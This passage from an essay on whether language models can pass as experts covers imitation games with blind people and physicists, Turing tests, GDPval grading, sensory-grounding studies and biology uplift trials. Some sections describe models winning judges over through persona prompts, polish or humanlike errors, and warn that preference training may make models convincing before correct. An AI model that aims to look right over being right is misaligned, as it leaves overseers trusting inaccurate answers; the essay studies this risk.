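The mobility specialists scored 0.68 against sighted pretenders and the other sighted judges scored 0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). Arsal and colleagues say that the specialists' insight "appears not to be superior" to other sighted people's, but 39 specialists are too few to support that conclusion. The specialists' score was about halfway between those of the other sighted judges and the blind judges, as expected if years of working with blind people had taught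 them part of what blind people know. The result is also consistent with the specialists having no advantage. The study did not ask them to pretend to be blind, which would have tested more directly what they had learned.

### Who can judge

Blind judges were better than sighted judges at exposing people who pretended to be blind, but worse at exposing people who pretended to be sighted. Both groups read the same 32 accounts, so this reversal is hard to explain by the length of the accounts or by one group being better at judging in general. Each group seems to have used knowledge of its own life. Blind people who pretended to be sighted were convincing enough to other blind people, who had the same gaps in their knowledge of what sighted people do.

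In the second physics test, some markers knew even less. The two social scientists who were unfamiliar with Collins's work gave the specialists 19, Collins 20, the astronomers 17 and the informed social scientists 19. Their scores for the best and worst groups differed by three points, compared with ten when specialists did the marking, and they ranked the groups in a different order. Collins takes this to show that the public are "very easy to fool". Two people are a small sample of the public, but anyone who didn't know which answers were right would probably struggle to do much better. All the answers were about physics and came from people used to explaining things in writing.

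A scientific education did not reliably help markers tell the groups apart. Collins later asked two physicists, one working in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics, to mark the same answers. Their university did little work on gravitational waves. One of them gave the specialists 25 and every other group 18 or 19. That marker recognised the specialists but put Collins with the outsiders, perhaps because of his style. The other's marks were close to random, at 19, 18, 19 and 17.

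This counts against the view of Physics World's reviewer, who expected a physicist from another specialism to referee better than a fluent sociologist. Collins, marking the same answers, scored the specialists ten points above the astronomers. But a referee judges a whole paper, including its mathematics and data, and a physicist's training may help more with that than with short answers in words.

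Collins also made mistakes as a judge. He gave the specialists 23 when their colleagues gave them 27, and gave himself 28 when those colleagues gave him 25. He rechecked his low marks and found he had marked one answer carelessly and misjudged two others because he had lost touch with the field. A former insider can still tell specialists from outsiders but be wrong about a point on which the specialists have changed their minds.

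A judge's confidence is only a limited guide to whether the judge is right. In *Who are you?*, interrogators who identified the right person were 86% confident on average. Those who chose the wrong person were less confident, by a statistically significant margin, but still averaged 72%.

An overseer who finds a model's answers on detector noise convincing is in much the same position as the social scientists who gave everyone between 17 and 20. The overseer can't tell much from that impression about whether a specialist would agree, so they need judges who currently work in that particular field. Knowing something about the field helps, but unevenly. The informed social scientists ranked the groups much as the specialists did, which suggests that people can learn to recognise good answers before they can write them. But although they could tell that the specialists were better, they gave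 the astronomers, who knew the neighbouring subject and wrote plausibly about this one, 23, four points more than the specialists did.

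## Language models before expert judges

The judges in the best-known recent test of whether a model can pass as a person needed no special knowledge. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had students and paid online participants exchange messages with a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of its games, which was not significantly different from how often they chose the human.

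Both models had a persona prompt, which told them to play a particular character. Without such a prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, according to the UC San Diego news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The prompt changed the model's manner but added no knowledge of physics or medicine, so expertise cannot explain why its score doubled with the prompt. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, won 23% of its games, slightly more than the 21% won by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that knows far more.

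Bergen says that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. A physicist and a bus driver would do equally well as the human in such a test, so a model's matching them doesn't show whether it has the expertise of either.

Results also vary with the set-up. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit, and all but one of its participants identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, as the machine. In Jones and Bergen's study, the San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on their own campus. If so, they were using inside knowledge as a physicist judge does, but on a small scale.

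### Passing as a member of a group

Finnish researchers Segersven and Henttonen (2026) brought the sociologists' version of the game to language models in *Cultural Competence in Context*. In May 2026, they had 36 people in Finland each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge wrote at least three questions and saw both answers side by side. The researchers expected the judges to identify the model, because Finnish makes up little of models' training text and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish.

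In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of 0.03. Because there were so few games, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges who always made a choice would be right about two-thirds of the time, so the result does not rule out a useful ability to spot the model.

The judges also explained their choice after every question, which shows what misled them. The researchers sorted these 178 assessments by the main reason each judge gave.

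| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
| What the judge believed about how models behave | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. In 23 assessments they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were correct in only 2. When the pretender is a person, language is usually the judges' most reliable clue, because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. Here the pretender was a model that wrote colloquially, which the judges did not expect. The categories are rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the assessments, but the language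 clue failed too often for misclassification to explain it.

This is weaker evidence that the model has a Finn's knowledge of Finland than the ratio suggests. The judges knew that one of the two players was a machine, so they looked for signs of a machine. A judge trying to catch a foreigner would have asked different questions. The model also had instructions to play down what it knew. Its role prompt, which it wrote at the researchers' request, includes the line "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful".

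Only a few small games have used practitioners as judges and a model as the pretender. In a pilot study, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers could ask ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber anything they thought would tell the two apart. The model passed in several areas of climbers' talk, handling slang and facts well, but it fell short on bodily experience and was unconvincing about fear.

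Professional programmers have played the game too. Segersven and Mannila's *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* includes an exchange in which a programmer, acting as judge, asks what the players do when they are stuck. The model answers with an orderly series of steps, from reading the error messages to asking colleagues. The human says that it depends on the problem, and that when really stuck they ask a colleague they think knows the topic. The judge correctly picks the human, explaining that a straightforward answer is suspicious because programming problems differ, and that the model's answer has the list-like commas of AI writing.

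The first reason comes from knowing programming and the second from knowing chatbots. An excellent programmer who wrote in tidy lists would fail on the second. Writing style seems to matter in ordinary Turing tests as well. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that linguistic features of the answers predicted which player interrogators would choose when they compared people with GPT-4 or GPT-5. One exchange between programmers cannot show how often specialists judge by style, but anyone testing a model's expertise will have to prevent judges from relying on it, whether it leads them to the right answer or the wrong one.

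### Specialists reading answers

In most comparisons of models with specialists, judges read finished answers instead of asking questions. In an early example from 1972, recounted by Temtsin and colleagues, physicians found it hard to tell transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia, from those of a human. PARRY had no understanding of psychiatry or anything else, but its evasions and odd replies were what a physician would expect from such a patient.

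Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser set a harder task in 2023. They further trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. Judges had to pick Dennett's answer to each question out of five, four of which came from the model. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, where the researchers had predicted 80%, and on two questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while people with no special interest in philosophy scored close to chance.

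People who had spent years on the subject sometimes mistook the answers of a now very old model for Dennett's. But the judges were deciding what Dennett would say, so a weak argument in his voice would have scored better than a sound one he would never have made.

In a 2025 study by Hatch and colleagues, 13 therapists and ChatGPT replied to written descriptions of couples' problems. The 830 people who read the replies could rarely tell which were the therapists', and on the whole they rated ChatGPT's higher on principles of good therapy. These readers were members of the public, who are good judges of whether a reply sounds warm and understanding, but not necessarily of whether it would help the couple. Nobody in the study was in therapy, so it doesn't show that a model can beat professionals at their own work, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of this.

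### Blind grading of professional work

The largest study with specialists as judges, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested work rather than conversation. *GDPval* collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and lawyers. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and each task came from work they had done. For the main comparison, other specialists in the same occupation received a request, its background files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

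Each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three specialists compared each attempt with a professional's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, performed best. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

Scores have since risen substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes, so specialists may have preferred the models' work less often than the percentages suggest.

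The evidence on the newest models is less complete. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports dozens of test results but none for GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ran its own adaptation of the benchmark and placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With a gap that size, GPT-6 Astra would lose about 56% of head-to-head comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took about half as many turns per task, which may explain the gap. These Elo scores cannot be converted into the percentages that OpenAI published.

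Readers of a GDPval score also need to know who graded it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used the same kind of tasks with a small Google model as the judge, and checked that model against two others. Agreement between pairs of judges was 72% to 77%. This shows that the models judge similarly, but it is little evidence of how specialists would judge. Specialists agreed with GDPval's own automated grader in 66% of cases and with each other in 71%.

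If two specialists disagree in more than a quarter of comparisons, one specialist's preference is a noisy measure of quality. Patwardhan and colleagues found similar disagreement when they showed new graders the tasks that GPT-5, another 2025 model, had lost. In about 23% of the new ratings, the graders preferred the model's work. In a little under half, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. There is no matching figure for the professionals' losing work, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 failed badly more often than they did.

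The grading was not perfectly blind either, because a response's style or wording could hint at which model wrote it. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

High scores on GDPval are good evidence that models can do substantial parts of many jobs, which is contributory expertise, but poor evidence that they have interactional expertise. The graders never questioned whoever had produced the work, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. The requests also spell out nearly everything. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to look and what was wanted. In Collins and Evans's ranking of expertise, someone who can do a field's work can also talk about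 it. This would have to be tested for models, since a model might prepare an excellent audit and be unable to say why an experienced auditor would distrust one of the figures.

### Preferred and wrong

One of the GDPval tasks asks an accountant for the profit and loss of a music tour. Suppose a band earned $300,000 in the United States and £100,000 in Britain, the tour cost $410,000, and a pound was worth $1.30. One accountant submits a bare spreadsheet that converts the British income to $130,000 and reports a profit of $20,000. Another submits a polished report with a summary for the band's manager, a chart for each country and a paragraph on where to cut costs, but it adds the pounds to the dollars without converting them and reports a loss of $10,000.

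A grader who recalculates the total will reject the better-looking report because its total is wrong. A grader who only reads the two reports may well prefer it, since it has every section a tour account should have and nothing in it seems odd. The band's manager may prefer it too, and cancel the next tour because of the wrong total. The report could pass as a colleague's work and win the comparison despite the error, because it doesn't look like the work of a machine or an amateur.

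GDPval suggests that graders' preferences reflect appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude scored higher overall. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, especially the layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. These results do not show that graders chose wrong answers over right ones. Appearance is also part of professional work, since a client has reason to care if the text on a slide is cut off. But the score does not separate appearance from accuracy. This matters more when developers train models on such preferences, because the models may learn to be convincing faster than they learn to be right.

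Whether someone passes as an insider can also differ from whether they are right. Collins scored nearly as high as the physicists while holding an outdated belief about tunnels. Conversely, judges in a Turing test would easily spot a model that answered every question correctly within two seconds, and would mark it down for that. The Finnish model's prompt included an instruction to forget details occasionally. Such humanlike forgetting doesn't help a funding officer who wants to know whether a detector will work.

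### The missing experiment

The games with climbers and programmers show that practitioners can question a model directly, but nobody has established human baselines for the results. If climbers caught a model in 70% of games, the figure would mean little unless we also knew how often they catch someone who knows climbing only from extensive reading, or someone who has spent ten years among climbers but never climbed.

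An experiment in gravitational-wave physics could supply the scale by having three groups of people play alongside the model. The first would be working physicists in the field. The second would be immersed outsiders, who have spent years in the physicists' company without doing physics, as Collins had by 2000. The third would be well-read outsiders, who have studied the journals for months but never met the people who write them. Another physicist would judge, questioning two hidden players for an hour and then saying of each whether they were a working physicist. The organisers would draw both players at random from the three groups and the model. Sometimes both would be physicists and sometimes neither, so the judge could not simply pick the better of the two.

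The questioning should be live, so that a judge can follow up on what a smooth answer leaves out. The benefit is uncertain. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, found that people reading transcripts identified models less accurately than people who had done the questioning, while later research found little difference. But those judges were all trying to identify a human, and follow-up questions probably matter more to a physicist, who can tell which part of an answer should have been harder to give.

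Style needs more careful control when some of the players are language models. An editor who doesn't know who wrote each answer could rewrite them all in plain prose of similar length, and delay the quick ones. Collins and Evans describe a similar ideal game, in which questions and judgements keep to the technical substance of the field and nothing reveals a player's background. Judges could still ask which of two papers deserves attention, since that tests domain-specific discrimination. Editing could remove revealing hesitations, so some games should use unedited answers for comparison.

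Judges would also say which player they would rather consult. Specialists who had not seen the verdicts would check the answers to every question with a settled or calculable solution, such as how a more powerful laser changes a detector's sensitivity. The organisers could then see how often the model passed, how often judges preferred it, how often it was right, and where these results differed.

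At least two models should play. A language-only model would test what a model can learn from text alone, and a leading model would show how well the models available to overseers perform. A third could have access to the field's private correspondence. *Who are you?* describes a system that used ten years of one author's messages to impersonate that author to friends and colleagues. A collaboration of physicists could build a similar system from its emails if the members agreed.

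The main obstacle is the small number of specialists. Estimating how often judges take a given kind of player for a physicist, to within ten percentage points, requires nearly 100 independent verdicts. For three groups of people and two models, that is almost 500 verdicts, or about 250 hour-long games. A field with a few hundred members could hardly provide that many, and judges who played repeatedly would learn to recognise the models' answers. A larger field, such as nursing or structural engineering, would be easier to start with.

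If the judges often mistook well-read outsiders for physicists, the questions were too easy and a model's success would mean nothing. If they caught the well-read outsiders and accepted the immersed ones, the test would be working as Collins and Evans designed it. A language-only model that then did as well as the immersed outsiders would have interactional expertise by their standard, without having spoken to a physicist. Collins and Thorne's view that models remain like well-read outsiders would be wrong, at least for that field. If the model did no better than the well-read outsiders, a direct comparison would strongly support Collins and Thorne's view for the first time. If only the leading model passed, something other than text prediction, such as practice or tool use, would have to explain the difference.

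Judges might also identify the immersed outsiders. That would count against the strong interactional hypothesis, unless these outsiders had too little immersion. A model could still pass in such a field by learning some of the work.

For an overseer, checking whether the answers are correct could matter more than any of this. Suppose the judges caught the model nearly every time, but its answers were more accurate than the physicists'. The funding officer should then want its advice on questions of that kind, even though it would never pass as a colleague. The worst result would be a model that passed and that judges preferred to their own colleagues, but that made more errors than those colleagues, because the judges, if asked, would tell an overseer that it was excellent.

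## What models learn about senses, hands and unwritten craft

Accountants and physicists do much of their work in writing, which suits a model that learned from text. Colour, taste and laboratory skill should be harder, because people know colours and tastes through their senses, learn to handle cells or lasers largely by practice, and leave much of what they know unwritten.

### Colour from words alone

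Red looks more like orange than like green, so a model that has picked up how colours look should treat the word "red" as closer to "orange" than to "green". In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and two similar models do this. The models learned from text alone and are tiny by today's standards. They represent each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar the lists were for each pair of colour words. They measured how similar the colours themselves look using CIELAB, a standard map of colours on which distance matches the difference people see. They placed 18 common colour words on the map using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples.

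They then compared the two sets of similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis. This measures whether words that are close together in the model are also close together on the map, so the model's numbers for "red" do not have to resemble anything red. The researchers scored the match from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and BERT's best score was 0.26. Given two pairs of colour words, BERT and the map would agree on which pair was more alike about 63% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

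In another comparison, the researchers fitted a formula that turned a model's numbers into positions on the map, then tested it on samples they had held back. For BERT, the formula explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in position than it did with the map scrambled. A much simpler method, counting which words appear near each colour word, scored about 70 points. So fairly simple methods seem able to recover the rough layout of colours from ordinary writing. Colour words that often occur in set phrases matched the map less well, presumably because a phrase like "red tape" has nothing to do with how red looks.

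In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three OpenAI models directly to rate how similar two colours, notes or flavours are, after showing them three examples of people's ratings. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. The best model reached 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.89 for both colour and loudness, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes an oboe sound different from a violin.

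The score for consonants is better than it looks, because no model could have matched the human ratings very closely. When the researchers split their listeners into halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at only 0.46. Like Western listeners, the models also rated notes exactly an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together.

The high score for colour is less impressive because the models received colours as codes that state the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could partly succeed by comparing numbers. The names of flavours such as quinine and MSG contain no such measurements, and taste is one of the areas where the models did worst. Still, the pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and the models' ratings matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's.

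### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked beyond the similarity between notes to a much wider range of concepts. They took about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense (for example, how much they experience "flower" by smelling), and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet and other parts of the body. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images.

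People differ in their ratings too, so the researchers compared a model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

| Model | General scales (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
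| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any scale for the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, more writing about movement could close the gap. The second is closer to the views of Dreyfus and Harnad.

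Images seem to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26%. But the models in each pair differed in much more than images, and Marjieh and colleagues had found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which it could not have learned from pictures. Tests in which a model judges pictures directly are more convincing. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o judged photographs of 360 rocks, and its judgements correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.73 for texture.

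A rating scale is also an odd way to find out what a model knows. Few people could readily say how much they experience "justice" with their torso, and part of the skill is guessing how other people use the scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings to see whether the gap would close. Before this training, the model's pattern of similarities between English words correlated with people's at only 0.19. Training on English ratings raised the figure to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised it to 0.58. Training on the Dutch ratings also improved the model's match with people on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

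The model had no body, and this version had not been trained on any ratings of movement, so it must already have held some relevant information that it was not using when it answered. But the improvement depended on the task. When the researchers trained another version on sensory ratings rewritten as questions and answers, it hardly got better at giving ratings. The training may therefore have taught the model more about how to do the rating task than about touch or smell.

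*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a test in which 21 models named properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in two earlier experiments. This task is closer to conversation than rating concepts from 0 to 5, because people in conversation list what comes to mind. People given this task often mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin, which is evidence that the rating scale does not explain the whole gap. The models' answers were not necessarily wrong, since a good definition of justice need not mention a bodily sensation.

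Researchers can use invented words to test sensory associations without memorised facts. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes a program that predicts sensory ratings from learned representations of words. Its predictions for invented words correlated fairly well with how often people picked those words as fitting sound (0.69), sight (0.56) and taste (0.54). The correlations for smell (0.18) and touch (0.16) were too weak to distinguish from chance.

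Smell could help show whether models are limited by a shortage of text or by the lack of a body. English speakers find smells hard to name, but Majid and Burenhult found that speakers of Jahai, a hunter-gatherer language of the Malay Peninsula, name them as easily as colours (cited in *AromaGen*, 2026). If a model trained on a language like Jahai did much better with smells than one trained on English, that would suggest the limit is a shortage of text, but there is probably far too little written Jahai to run the test. In English, GPT-4o can recover from text some of the relations people perceive between smells. When a model tried to identify scents from the descriptions of people who had sniffed them, its results were uneven, though a person reading the same vague descriptions might not have done much better.

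### Colour for people who have never seen it

Like language models, blind people learn about colour without seeing it, so they provide a comparison that rating studies lack. They did well at passing as sighted in the imitation games, but those games did not show which facts about appearance they had learned. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

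Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can work out a good deal about its shape and feathers, but very little about whether it is brown or green. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it easiest to put into words.

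Xu and colleagues cite other studies which found that people born with little or no sight respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. The two findings are consistent if the relations between colours are easier to learn from language than the colours of particular things. For example, a person can learn that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what colour a flamingo is.

A language model has probably read thousands of remarks about the colour of any one animal, while a blind adult has heard only a few, so the model can recite colours that the blind adult would have to guess. But the blind adult, unlike the model, has touched fur and feathers, has a sense of size from moving about, and can use this experience to infer what nobody has mentioned. Agreement between the two would suggest that seeing a thing is not always necessary for knowing what it looks like, which is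 all that Collins's claim about talk requires. It would not show that they had learned in the same way.

### The lead that nobody mentioned

Craft differs from colour because the missing knowledge may be easy to put into words. The TEA laser builders who worked from circuit diagrams failed because nobody had told them to keep a lead short. Those who could have told them had no reason to mention it. Their own lasers worked, and the lead was one of dozens of details, most of which made no difference.

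People usually notice such a detail when something fails. Two groups follow the same diagram, one laser works and the other doesn't, and somebody has to find out how the lasers differ. That person can then describe the difference in a sentence. Later builders read it, textbooks explain the inductance behind it, and eventually a manufacturer may sell a unit with the lead already the right length, so users never need to hear about the problem.

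The same process explains why, as Collins and Thorne observe, scientists never put all of their field's tacit knowledge into words. A complete description of a working laser would have to include the height of the bench, the length of every wire and the weather. Researchers have to leave most of this out, and they can't yet know which omission will matter. By the time they find out, they are building something else, which has requirements they haven't noticed.

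A model trained on today's text can read about the short lead. A model trained on everything in print in 1970 could not have read about it, but it might have worked out the need for one, because the effect of long wires on fast electrical pulses was already standard theory. Human builders had access to the same theory and still put the capacitor on the bench. To apply the theory, they would first have had to suspect that the wire was the problem.

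### Troubleshooting on paper

Biologists have turned this sort of problem into written tests, in which each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on such questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A model can beat experts on these tests while getting most of the answers wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that on a related test about laboratory work with human pathogens, a score of 31% is better than the median expert's, even though each expert answered questions chosen to suit their field. A low expert score may mean that the questions are very hard, that specialists know little outside their own part of a field, or that experts disagree with the people who wrote the questions. In each case, someone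 who hears only that a model "outperforms experts" will expect it to be right far more often than it is.

A harder test uses knowledge that is not online. OpenAI asked specialists to write out 52 laboratory procedures, changing several steps in any that came from a publication, and to write three questions about each. In every question, a realistic mistake had spoiled the result. Twelve experts with PhDs answered the questions for comparison. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored highest of the models tested, but every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the experts' scores.

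o3 beat 94% of the experts on one test but scored below the 80th percentile of experts on the other. This is roughly what the TEA laser case suggests, since a model should do worse where fewer people have written the answer down. The comparison is loose because the tests covered different subjects and, with twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people. A model just below that mark may still have beaten most of them without having read the procedures beforehand.

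*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) based its questions on what scientists had done, which gets closer to everyday practice. The researchers found 149 cases in which a scientist had changed a published procedure for a new experiment, then asked nine models to make the change. A good answer has to account for earlier choices and later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts fell well short of full marks. Because the marking scheme came from the scientist's own modification, a model could lose marks for a different change that would have worked, though specialists reviewed the tasks to remove poor ones.

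### Novices at the bench

None of these tests involves touching anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a model's knowledge helps a beginner who has to do the work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught them the techniques. Their five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

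The main measure was success in the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show much about that measure. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results slightly favoured the models. People who had the models got further at 21 of 22 stages of the work. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

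The models' clearest benefit was in growing human cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. This is surprising because growing cells depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. The researchers had expected the task to be hard for that reason, yet more than half of the people without models succeeded. YouTube may be part of the explanation, since both groups named it as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and videos may show somatic knowledge that nobody can write down.

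People did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some failures therefore came from the models' written advice rather than people's manual skill, so we shouldn't treat the whole trial as a comparison of book learning and skill.

### Why paper and bench disagree

The same kind of help has a much larger effect on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, a more than threefold improvement. This is above 2.62, the top of the range from the bench trial, so the bench trial's small sample cannot easily explain the whole difference, although the participants and tasks differed.

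Part of the difference comes from who describes the problem. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already decided which details are relevant, such as the liquid turning cloudy on the second day. A novice at the bench sees a cloudy liquid, a label in unfamiliar handwriting and an incubator with its door ajar, and has to choose what to tell the model. If they don't mention the door, the model may give a good answer to the wrong problem. The same difficulty arose with Dreyfus's surgeon, because a fluent adviser can reason only about what somebody has put into words.

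Novices then have to check the answer, which they are badly placed to do. A trained biologist will often notice a wrong list of materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became surer that models would have helped.

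Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have given the model the information about the door. But people who used models more, or sent more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so more of the same use would probably not have been enough.

A demonstration by OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio suggests that a model's advice may be more useful to somebody who can carry it out properly and report accurately what happened. They had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a standard procedure over several rounds of laboratory experiments, with the model analysing the results of each round before proposing new ideas. There was no comparison group. The bench trial used models from the middle of 2025, which later ones have overtaken, so it is better evidence of what a novice can do with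 good written advice than of how good the advice has since become.

### Putting a teacher's habits into words

Models learn from what people write, but they might also help to write down what experts have never managed to say. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutors. Earlier researchers had collected exchanges in which a child makes a mistake, along with replies by novice tutors and expert teachers. They had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to reply, and turned the interviews into a three-step guide.

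Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. Three groups of about 90 people, none of whom had tutored mathematics, then replied to five mistakes each. One group first read GPT-4o's guide, one read the guide from the interviews, and one read neither. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the averages with the scores of expert teachers' replies to the same children. Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the interview guide scored 0.43 below. Those with GPT-4o's guide scored 0.09 above, a difference too small to be meaningful.

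The gap between the two guides was statistically significant, but about four fifths of it came from caring. The researchers found no significant difference in usefulness. The model's guide had tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60% of the replies by novices who read it opened with something like "Good try". In the interview guide, encouragement was one of many options. So the model had found a real habit in the experts' replies and described it in a form that beginners could follow immediately. It is unclear whether the experts had been unable to describe this habit or had thought it too obvious to stress.

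A separate test also suggests that the model had extracted more than good manners. GPT-4o wrote the replies, using either the guide it had drawn from the exchanges or general teaching tips from two universities and colleges. Replies based on the general tips were at least as caring, but those based on the model's own guide were more useful. Guides drawn from only one to three exchanges gave unstable results, and an older, weaker model given the full set wrote guides that did not help.

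The scores came from GPT-4o, which might favour the sort of reply that language models recommend. Cho and colleagues therefore compared its scores with ratings from eight experienced tutors. The two agreed quite well on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters more to a child who is stuck. Nobody measured whether any children learned more.

Tutoring by text was a favourable case because the replies the model read contained everything the experts did to help the child. The laser builders' short lead would have been missing from a transcript of their conversations, but a model or person with reason to look at that wire could have seen it in a photograph of the bench.

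## Judging new, fringe and disputed claims

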